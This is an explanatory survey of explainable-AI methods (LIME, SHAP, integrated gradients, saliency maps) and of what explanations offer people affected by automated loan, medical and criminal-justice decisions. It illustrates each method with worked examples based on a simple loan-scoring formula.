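# Explainable AI tools: their goals, their use in monitoring models, and the recourse they give people affected by automated decisions

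## What explanations of a model's decisions are for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that develops ways to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use such models to score people, and often nobody, not even the engineers who built the model, can see from the model itself why someone scored low. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, trace the interest in explaining automated decisions back to the expert systems of the 1970s, programs that applied rules written by people. Models that learn from data made the problem harder, and DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later set up a programme called XAI.

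### A model and a refused loan

A model here is a procedure that turns facts about a case, such as income or age, into a number. These facts are called features. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit records of past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay. The model then gives each new case a score, and the organisation that uses the model, called the deployer, sets a threshold that turns the score into a decision.

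Take a lender whose model has three features, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.3 × years in job

The lender approves anyone who scores 2.0 or more. One applicant has an income of 30, debts of 10 and two years in her job. Her score is 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the lender refuses her. The average applicant has an income of 40, debts of 8 and four years in the job, and scores 4.0 − 1.6 + 1.2 = 3.6. Her score is 0.4 below the approval threshold and 2.0 below the average, and someone who asks why she did badly could be asking about either gap.

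Anyone can read this model. An extra thousand of debt lowers the score by 0.2 points, whatever else is on the form. A real credit model would be much harder to read. Many lenders now use gradient-boosted trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions (is income above 25? is debt below 5?) that ends in a number, and boosting adds up a great many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes the result as hundreds of trees with no table of coefficients to give a regulator. Each tree may use several features, so, as *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) points out, it is hard to tell how much any one feature contributes. An extra thousand of debt might lower a new customer's score a lot and leave the score of a customer of twenty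 years unchanged. Neural networks have the same problem on a larger scale, with thousands to billions of parameters, hardly any of which correspond to something on the application form.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses "black box" both for models that are too complex to understand and for models that their owners keep secret, even if the secret formula is simple.

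Even someone with full access to the model would still have to decide whom to compare the applicant with. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a borrower with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of his available revolving credit. The delinquency accounted for the largest part of his shortfall when he was compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed. Under the same model, his credit use accounted for the largest part when he was compared with people who had passed with payment histories more like his own and who used 27% of their credit on average.

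### Who asks, and what they need

Developers want explanations in order to find faults, such as a model's reliance on a signal that only happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. Once the model is in use, its deployer wants to know whether it still behaves as it did in testing. Auditors check whether it follows rules, such as those on discrimination. Operators, such as the loan officers or doctors who see its output, must decide when to rely on it. People affected by a lender's or hospital's decision want to know what can be done about the result. United States law already requires banks to explain a refusal.

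Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by the Washington research institute Brookings, compares the goals that engineers, organisations deploying AI systems and policymakers set for explanations. All three groups wanted assurance that a system works, but only engineers stressed control over it, and only policymakers stressed the agency of the people it affects. Different goals call for different explanations. A developer may want a dashboard for testing hypothetical cases and competing definitions of fairness, while a credit applicant may only need to know that a late payment lowered her credit score. Newman also reports 2020 interviews with roughly 30 people at 20 organisations that used explainability tools. Most used them internally, as sanity checks for their own engineers. They found it difficult to provide explanations to end users, partly because of privacy risks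 and partly because good explanations were hard to produce in real time.

Explaining a single output cannot answer some of the questions people have about a model. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* reports, for example, that before trusting a system for cancer prognosis, radiologists wanted to know how it compares with human experts, what data it was trained on, which cases are difficult for it, and whether it has information that they lack. The people giving and receiving an explanation can also have conflicting interests. The same chapter mentions that borrowers who learn that their account balance matters might move money into the account for a few days, which gives a lender a reason to disclose less.

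### Justification, recourse and contestation

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, sort the purposes of explanations into three categories. One is justification, which concerns the model as a whole and whether using it on a given population is defensible at all. The relevant evidence is the model's track record, its treatment of different groups and the legitimacy of what it measures. Experts have to produce that evidence, and the burden of proof lies with the developers and the deployer.

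Recourse is a person's ability to get a better decision in future by taking steps open to them. A rejected job applicant can act on learning that one more internship would have brought an interview, but not on learning that being three years younger would have. Discussions of recourse usually assume a cooperative setting, in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and wants to know how to meet the standard.

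In contestation, by contrast, the affected person demands that the deployer revoke a past decision because it was wrong. This makes the two sides adversaries, since the deployer may prefer that nobody finds the error. Huang and Grote set a fairly low standard for the information the person needs. It must show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, but need not be enough to overturn the decision by itself.

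The loan shows how an explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that she would have had the loan with an income of 34. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the decision to change. It is correct, because 3.4 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 2.0, and it is helpful for recourse. But suppose that her debts are really 6 and a clerk typed 10. Her true score is 3.0 − 1.2 + 0.6 = 2.4, and the lender should have approved her. The statement about income is still true of the model, but it doesn't reveal the mistake, and she may spend a year seeking a pay rise that she never needed. It also wouldn't help an auditor who wants to know whether these three features predict repayment at all.

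Huang and Grote describe a mortgage applicant who is refused because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual about that ratio would expose the error, but many other counterfactuals are also true, and nothing ensures that she receives that one. They suggest it would be simpler for the bank to show her the record and ask whether it is right. In cases of discrimination, the explanations needed for recourse and for contestation differ even more. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" gives the applicant strong grounds for complaint but no useful advice. The features that a decision-maker is not allowed to use tend to be ones that people cannot change, so Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes.

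The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in *What goes into an explanation?* that the reasons for a decision can help a person challenge it or change their behaviour. This guidance seems more optimistic because the ICO has in mind a fuller account than one counterfactual. It also lists information about the data used in a decision as a separate type of explanation, so that people can spot incorrect inputs. The disagreement is mostly about how much information the deployer provides.

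### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation of a complex model usually comes from a separate procedure run after training. Such post-hoc explanations can be wrong about the model. An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility is how convincing people find it. If the lender told the applicant that a missed payment had counted against her, she might well believe it, even though the formula has no input for missed payments.

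Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse how convincing an explanation is with its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and that this confusion is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it, which may be worse than having no explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from good results with users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with the model's computation.

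They think perfect faithfulness is too much to ask, because an explanation simplifies and so loses some information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, and decide whether that is enough for the intended use.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin goes further and argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, so the original could be discarded. Since explanations don't match the model everywhere, some are wrong, and a person facing a parole board can't tell which. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.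 But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so race could have helped to predict the scores even if COMPAS used no information about race.

For high-stakes decisions Rudin would therefore use models that people can read directly, like the loan formula or a short list of rules. Rudin calls the usual objection, that such models are less accurate, a myth where the data are structured, meaning tables of meaningful features. One example predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors; otherwise it predicts none. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. (If staff mistype 1% of those inputs, about 73% of the completed forms will contain at least one error.) The comparison is weaker evidence about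 complexity than it looks, because Rudin grants that COMPAS would probably be readable too if its owner published it. It is better evidence against buying a model whose workings are secret. Rudin proposes a rule to address both complexity and secrecy: nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require whoever introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

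Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives a mathematical reason to expect simple models to perform as well as complex ones. When outcomes are noisy, as with crime or loan defaults, two people with identical records may have different outcomes, so no model can predict them perfectly. Many quite different models then perform about equally well, and a set that large is likely to include some simple ones. The argument does not apply to images or language, where the input largely determines the answer, and Rudin accepts that enormous neural networks dominate there.

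Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support this, though readable models are sometimes slightly less accurate. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.843 for a readable model and 0.844 for the best opaque one. The readable model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque one took about nineteen minutes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) found a larger gap across 13 datasets. Black boxes had an average AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it, of 0.917, against 0.900 for a readable model that adds up one curve per feature. Rudin would object that fixed datasets hide the main benefit of a readable model, which is that analysts notice errors in the data and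 fix them. Selbæk and Hammer say their figures do not settle the matter, which also depends on auditing, recourse and contestability.

Readable models have drawbacks too. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as loan default, so a lender would have to try several methods. The methods that force a model to stay small also took much longer to train. *No silver bullet* notes that "readable" has no rigorous definition and argues that even decision trees need explaining, and Jacovi and Goldberg want anyone who calls a model inherently interpretable to prove it.

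The stronger replies to Rudin concern cases where a readable model is not available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* cites the view that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives patients the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This argument applies only where the opaque model is better, which Sokol and Flach think is likely for images and sound. They add that, whichever kind of model is more accurate, many systems already exist and the people responsible for them cannot always rebuild them. A bank that bought its scoring model from a vendor ten years ago can still enter applications, record the scores, and try to build an explanation from those.

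## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Several widely used tools build explanations from a model's scores alone. They change one loan application in many small ways, see how the score changes, and report the results as attributions. An attribution is a number for how much one feature contributed to one prediction. For example, a refused borrower might read that her income lowered her score by one point.

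### Fitting a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME fits a simple model, called a surrogate, that imitates the complex model for cases close to the one being explained. A credit model made of hundreds of trees may be far from linear overall but roughly linear among similar applicants.

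Suppose a model has classified an online post as being about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME first describes the post by which words it contains, a form people can read, even if the model itself works on long strings of numbers. It then deletes words at random to make thousands of altered posts and runs the model on each. It gives more weight to the altered posts that are closer to the original. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of words. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. With images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

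In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the complex model, x is the case, and G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from. L measures how badly a candidate g imitates f near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

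Each z is an altered case, and z′ is its list of present and absent words. D is a distance, and the width σ determines how quickly the weights shrink as the distance grows. The penalty Ω is zero for a surrogate with at most K words and infinite for a longer one. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks K words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then refits the surrogate using only those words.

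With 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. A prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes. They describe two cases that LIME can't handle. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of patches explains why, because the colour covers the whole image. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear surrogate will fit. LIME can measure this misfit and report it to the user, though, because it has the model's outputs for all its samples.

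If LIME varied the loan applicant's income, debts and years in her job, and kept all three in its explanation, it would return 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, the coefficients of the lender's formula. These are correct, but they are the same for every applicant, so she can't learn from them alone how much of the 2.0-point difference between her score and the average applicant's is due to her income. For that, she needs a comparison and a rule for dividing the difference among the inputs.

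### Shapley values

The most popular rule comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. What one employee adds may depend on who is already there. So imagine the employees arriving one at a time, credit each with the rise in profit on arrival, and average that credit over every possible order of arrival. The result is the employee's Shapley value:

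φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of employees, and the sum runs over every group S without employee i. The value v(S) is the profit when only group S works, so the second bracket is the profit i adds by joining that group. The first bracket is the proportion of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

When the rule is applied to a model, the features take the place of the employees, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models won't run with a blank input, so the missing features are usually filled in with values from many other people's records, called background data, and the outputs are averaged.

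Suppose a model has two features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The model outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the case to explain is (1, 1). The average output is 0.25 when neither feature is known, since one combination in four gives a 1. It rises to 0.5 when either feature is known to be 1, and to 1 when both are. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and 0.5 if it is revealed second, an average of 0.375. The second feature also gets 0.375, and the two add up to 0.75, the difference between the average output and the actual one.

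The Saabas method, a shortcut once used for decision trees, shows why averaging over orders matters. As *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) explains, the method follows the case down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the expected output when the tree asks about that feature. If the tree asks about the first feature and then the second, the first gets 0.25 and the second 0.5, although the two play identical roles. Lundberg and colleagues also found that changing a tree to depend more on a feature could lower that feature's Saabas value.

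Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called their version of these attributions SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They consider every method that explains a prediction by adding up one number per feature, LIME included, and ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and the starting value add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
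- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every group of other features, its attribution doesn't fall.

They show that only Shapley values satisfy all three, a result that rests on earlier theorems about games. This is the main theoretical argument for SHAP, but it applies only after someone has decided how to compute v(S). In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) found several ways to compute it in the literature, with very different results, and concluded that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless.

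### The loan applicant's attributions

In a linear model like the lender's, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so there is no need to go through the orders. A feature's attribution is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 40 | 0.1 × (30 − 40) | −1.0 |
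| Debt | 10 | 8 | −0.2 × (10 − 8) | −0.4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 4 | 0.3 × (2 − 4) | −0.6 |

The three attributions sum to −2.0, which is her score of 1.6 minus the average of 3.6. They account for the gap between her and the average applicant, not for the 0.4 points by which she missed the threshold. To explain the smaller gap, the lender could compare her with someone who scored exactly 2.0, but there are many such people, and the attributions depend on which one the lender chooses. Income accounts for all of the 0.4 if the other person's form differs from hers only in listing an income of 34, and debt accounts for all of it if the form differs only in listing debts of 8.

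A reference case chosen for convenience can be worse, because the attributions may then depend on how the data are coded. Chen and colleagues give a linear model with height, weight and gender as features, and compare a man with a reference person whose features are all zero. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the man are the same. With the average person as the reference, the coding makes no difference.

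The attributions may also be in units other than probability. Many credit models calculate the probability of default from log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. According to the documentation of SHAP, the software library that computes these values, the attributions for common types of tree model add up to the log-odds, not the probability. A borrower who reads that her debts "contributed 0.4" can't take that as 40 percentage points of risk.

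### Making the computation affordable

Three features form eight groups, but thirty form more than a billion, and the computer must run the model on many background records for each group. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for all models. Practical methods either estimate the values from a sample of groups or exploit the structure of a particular kind of model.

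Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP takes the first option. LIME already fits a linear model to lists of present and absent features, and they asked whether some choice of weights would turn its coefficients into Shapley values. They proved that a group of s features out of M must have the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of groups of that size. With ten features, a group of one or of nine has a weight of 0.1, and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty group and the full group, which forces the fitted model to match the average output and the actual output exactly. LIME's weights only fall with distance from the case, so it has no such guarantee.

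In the two-feature example, KernelSHAP must match 0.25 with nothing known and 1 with everything known, which leaves 0.75 to divide. The two groups with one known feature have equal weight, so the best fit gives each feature 0.375. For each of these groups, the fitted model predicts 0.625 instead of the true value of 0.5, because no sum of separate effects can reproduce a model that needs both features at once. LIME's weights with a very small σ, applied to the same four averages, would give each feature 0.5, for a total of 1.0 instead of 0.75.

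With more than a few dozen features, KernelSHAP can only sample the groups, so its estimates vary from run to run. Pairing each sampled group with its complement, the group of all the other features, reduces this noise. Chen and colleagues tested the main estimators on tree models, for which they could compute the correct values. Paired KernelSHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but with 280, methods that take more samples for the features whose effects vary most did better. *PolySHAP* (2026) later explained that pairing helps because it gives the same result as fitting a richer surrogate that includes the joint effects of pairs of features. The paper's own method fits such joint effects directly, and its estimates were more accurate than KernelSHAP's in the paper's experiments.

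Sampling is still slow for a whole dataset. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that precise estimates for their experiments on a kidney disease model with 333 features would have taken almost two days of processor time. Their alternative, TreeSHAP, has no sampling noise but works only for trees. In a tree with a depth of six, each prediction depends on at most six features, however many the dataset has. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once and records what proportion of the feature groups of each size would reach each leaf, so it never has to list the groups. For T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the work grows in proportion to T × L × D², while the direct method needs T × L × M × 2^M, where M is the number of features. With 30 features and a depth of six, the second figure is about 900 million times the first.

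TreeSHAP can be fast because a boosted model's score is a sum over its trees, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. This shortcut doesn't apply to a yes-or-no decision made by applying a threshold to the score, because the decision is not a sum. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that exact values are intractable for a range of tree-ensemble classifiers and neural networks. A bank can therefore use TreeSHAP to explain an applicant's score exactly, but that explanation doesn't cover the further step from the score to a refusal.

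TreeSHAP comes in two versions. One uses the counts of training cases that went down each branch, which the model file already contains. The other compares the case being explained with each record in a background dataset, for which the SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 records. This version is slower, and *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) speeds it up by grouping background records that give the same pattern of answers on the way to a leaf, so that the computer handles each pattern only once.

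### Integrated gradients for neural networks

Attributions for neural networks, which don't break up into small trees, can use gradients instead. The gradient for a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly, and software can compute the gradients for all of a network's inputs at once. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that the obvious attribution, each gradient multiplied by the feature's value, can miss a feature's contribution. In one example, a network has a single input, and its output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input would get no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1.

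Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the way from a reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along that line, and multiplying it by the change in the feature gives the attribution. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the change in the output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

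In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right figure, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. Shapley values would take far more computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and going through them in just one order would take 10,000 runs of the network.

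The baseline should represent the absence of signal. The suggested baseline is a black picture for images and, for text, an input in which all the numbers that stand for the words are zero. But a pixel that is black in the actual image matches a black baseline, so the formula gives it a score of zero even if the network recognises the object by its dark parts.

For the loan formula, with the average applicant as the baseline, integrated gradients again give −1.0, −0.4 and −0.6, because the gradients are constant. The two methods can differ when features interact. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first input is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assign it the whole output of 1. Shapley values give each input 0.5, since neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan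 and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. The choice doesn't arise for tree models, because their outputs jump at each threshold and have no useful gradients.

### Two ways of removing a feature

To compute v(S), a Shapley method must fill in the features outside S, and researchers disagree about how. One way is to draw them from the background data without regard to the known features:

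interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The other is to draw them only from cases that match the known features:

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) given that X_S = x_S ]

If the features are independent, the two come to the same thing. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an extreme case to show the difference. A model outputs x1 and ignores x2, but in the data x2 is always an exact copy of x1, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the case (1, 1), the values of v are:

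| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The only difference is in the row for x2. Fixing x2 doesn't change the model's output, but anyone who learns that x2 is 1 can infer that x1 is also 1. Averaging over the two orders gives interventional attributions of 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2, and conditional attributions of 0.25 for each.

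An interventional value measures how the model's output would change if someone altered one input and left the others alone, while a conditional value measures how much the expected output changes once one learns the feature's value.

The loan applicant's attributions above are interventional. Suppose that people with an income of 30 have been in their jobs for three years on average, that people with two years in the job earn 35 on average, and that debt is unrelated to either. Her conditional attributions are then −0.9 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.7 for years in the job. The total is still −2.0, but some of the negative attribution has moved from income to years in the job, because each helps predict the other.

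Janzing and colleagues favour the interventional version for explaining a model. They distinguish the applicant's real income from the number that someone types into the program. The typed numbers cause the program's output, whatever the causal relationships in the outside world, so the natural test is to change one number and see how the output changes. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute, but Janzing and colleagues consider the interventional averages the correct choice.

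The objection to the interventional method is that it runs the model on cases that don't exist. In the example, it sets x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, which never occur together. With a real credit model, it might combine an age of 19 with 20 years in the same job. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values in risk management because a model's output for impossible cases can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions.

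In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested each version on a task. For the first task, they trained a model to predict loan defaults using data from LendingClub, a site where people lend to each other. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set them to their averages one at a time, starting with the top-ranked, and measured how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model like this the interventional attribution is exactly the change in log-odds from setting a feature to its average. Still, that change is what matters to a borrower who wants to know how the bank's model used the information on her form.

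The second task used a model only to learn about biology. The data combined measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. The model tended to pick one gene, possibly the wrong one, from a correlated group. Conditional attributions spread the credit over the group, and ranking genes by these attributions recovered more of the 40.

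Conditional values can credit a feature the model never uses, which can both help and mislead an auditor looking for discrimination. Chen, Janizek and colleagues suggest using this property to detect a model that relies on a forbidden feature through its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it could convince an auditor that the model uses the forbidden feature when it doesn't. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was similar. A conditional attribution for race would be evidence that the scores differ with race, while an interventional one would be evidence about whether race is an input that affects them.

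Conditional values are also much harder to compute. Few people in a dataset have exactly the applicant's income, and perhaps nobody else has both her income and her debts. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that if each of her values is unique in the data, she is the only match for any group of known features. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same attribution, including those the model ignores. Researchers avoid this problem by matching on similar values or by training a second model to estimate the averages, but both approaches add errors that are hard to measure.

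The choice is often determined by the software's defaults. The SHAP library's tool for trees computes interventional values if the user supplies background data. Otherwise it uses the version of TreeSHAP based on training counts, which *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes as the most widely used in practice. This version roughly estimates conditional values, and it can give different attributions for two trees that compute the same function. In the copied-feature example, the attributions for a tree that tests only x1 are 0.5 for x1 and 0 for x2. A tree that tests x2 and then x1, and outputs x1 either way, computes the same function, but its attributions are 0.25 for each feature.

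## How far input attributions can be trusted

An attribution can be an exact Shapley value and still mislead its reader. An applicant who learns that her income lowered her score by one point will probably assume that another method would give a similar answer, and that a higher income would have helped. Researchers have tested both assumptions, as well as the more basic assumption that an attribution depends on what the model has learned.

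### Maps of randomised networks

Attributions for images usually take the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the largest attributions. A map that traces the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of why a network recognised the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the originals. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. In both tests, a map that explains what the original network learned should change.

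Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights regions using the last layer that keeps track of position, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network, produced nearly the same map even when every layer was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing routine that uses no model or training data. A developer can't use such a map to find a fault in a network, because a network without the fault would have the same map.

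For integrated gradients, randomizing the top layers reduced the correlation between the old and new attributions to about zero, but only when the comparison included their signs. The bird was still visible in the new attributions. The method multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline the image shows through whatever the gradients are.

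Later tests narrowed these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps from every method that leaves the gradients unmodified changed when the model's parameters were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps looked different from those of a random network.

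Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map could change with every parameter and still highlight the wrong pixels. Adebayo and colleagues proposed their tests as a way to rule methods out. Yet *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a new type of image classifier, finds that the maps change a lot, and suggests on that basis that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

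### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. They compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign, but seldom the numbers themselves, which are in different units.

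Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The refused loan from the earlier sections shows how they work. LIME's coefficients for income, debt and years in the job are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3, and the corresponding Shapley values are −1.0, −0.4 and −0.6. Ranked by absolute value, years in the job comes first and income last in LIME, while income comes first and debt last in the Shapley values.

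| Measure | What it counts | Result for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top two features that both lists contain | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Same, but only if the position matches | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Same, but only if the sign matches | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same, but only if both match | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full orderings, from −1 to 1 | −0.5 |
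| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs of features in the same order | 0.33 |

The two explanations differ widely, but both are correct. LIME gives the rate at which the model's output changes with each input, while the Shapley values divide the gap between her output and the average applicant's among the inputs.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. With a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies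 of the input, had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels. Random noise is unlikely to explain these disagreements, because the researchers either increased the number of samples until the attributions settled or used well over the recommended number.

One defense of these methods is that they answer different questions, as they do for the loan. The results on tabular data partly support this. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and both measure how sensitive the output is to a feature. Integrated gradients consistently agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, and both measure contributions. The conflicts among gradient methods were between these two groups. But the defense doesn't explain why, on news articles, integrated gradients were closer to the other gradient methods than to KernelSHAP, which also measures contributions.

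Whatever causes explanations to disagree, users have to choose between them. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP most often, 66.7% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of 14 practitioners (86%) resolved such conflicts at work by personal rules of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

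Intuition is a poor way to judge an attribution, because a correct explanation of a faulty model should look strange. Research that Krishna and colleagues cite also shows that whoever supplies explanations can manipulate them to mislead an auditor.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different attribution methods agree about it, with the developer controlling how much they agree. Users would not have to choose between methods, but this approach changes the model to suit the explanations, and two methods that agree can both be wrong.

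### Samples and baselines

The same method can also give different attributions for the same applicant each time it is run. Suppose the lender estimates the average applicant from a random sample of 100 people, and the standard deviations are 20 for income, 5 for debt and 4 for years in the job. The applicant's attributions for these three inputs will typically be off by about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.12, respectively. If debt and years in the job are unrelated, debt will overtake years in the job as the second-largest factor in about one sample in ten. This would almost never happen with a sample of 1,000 people, so the lender can fix the problem with more computation.

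More computation can't settle which baseline to use. The applicant's income has an attribution of −1.0 when she is compared with the average applicant. When she is compared with someone who has an income of 10, no debts and no time in the job, the attributions are +2.0 for income, −2.0 for debt and +0.6 for years in the job, so income now counts in her favour. Both sets of numbers are right, but an applicant who sees only one can't tell that a different baseline would have changed the sign for income.

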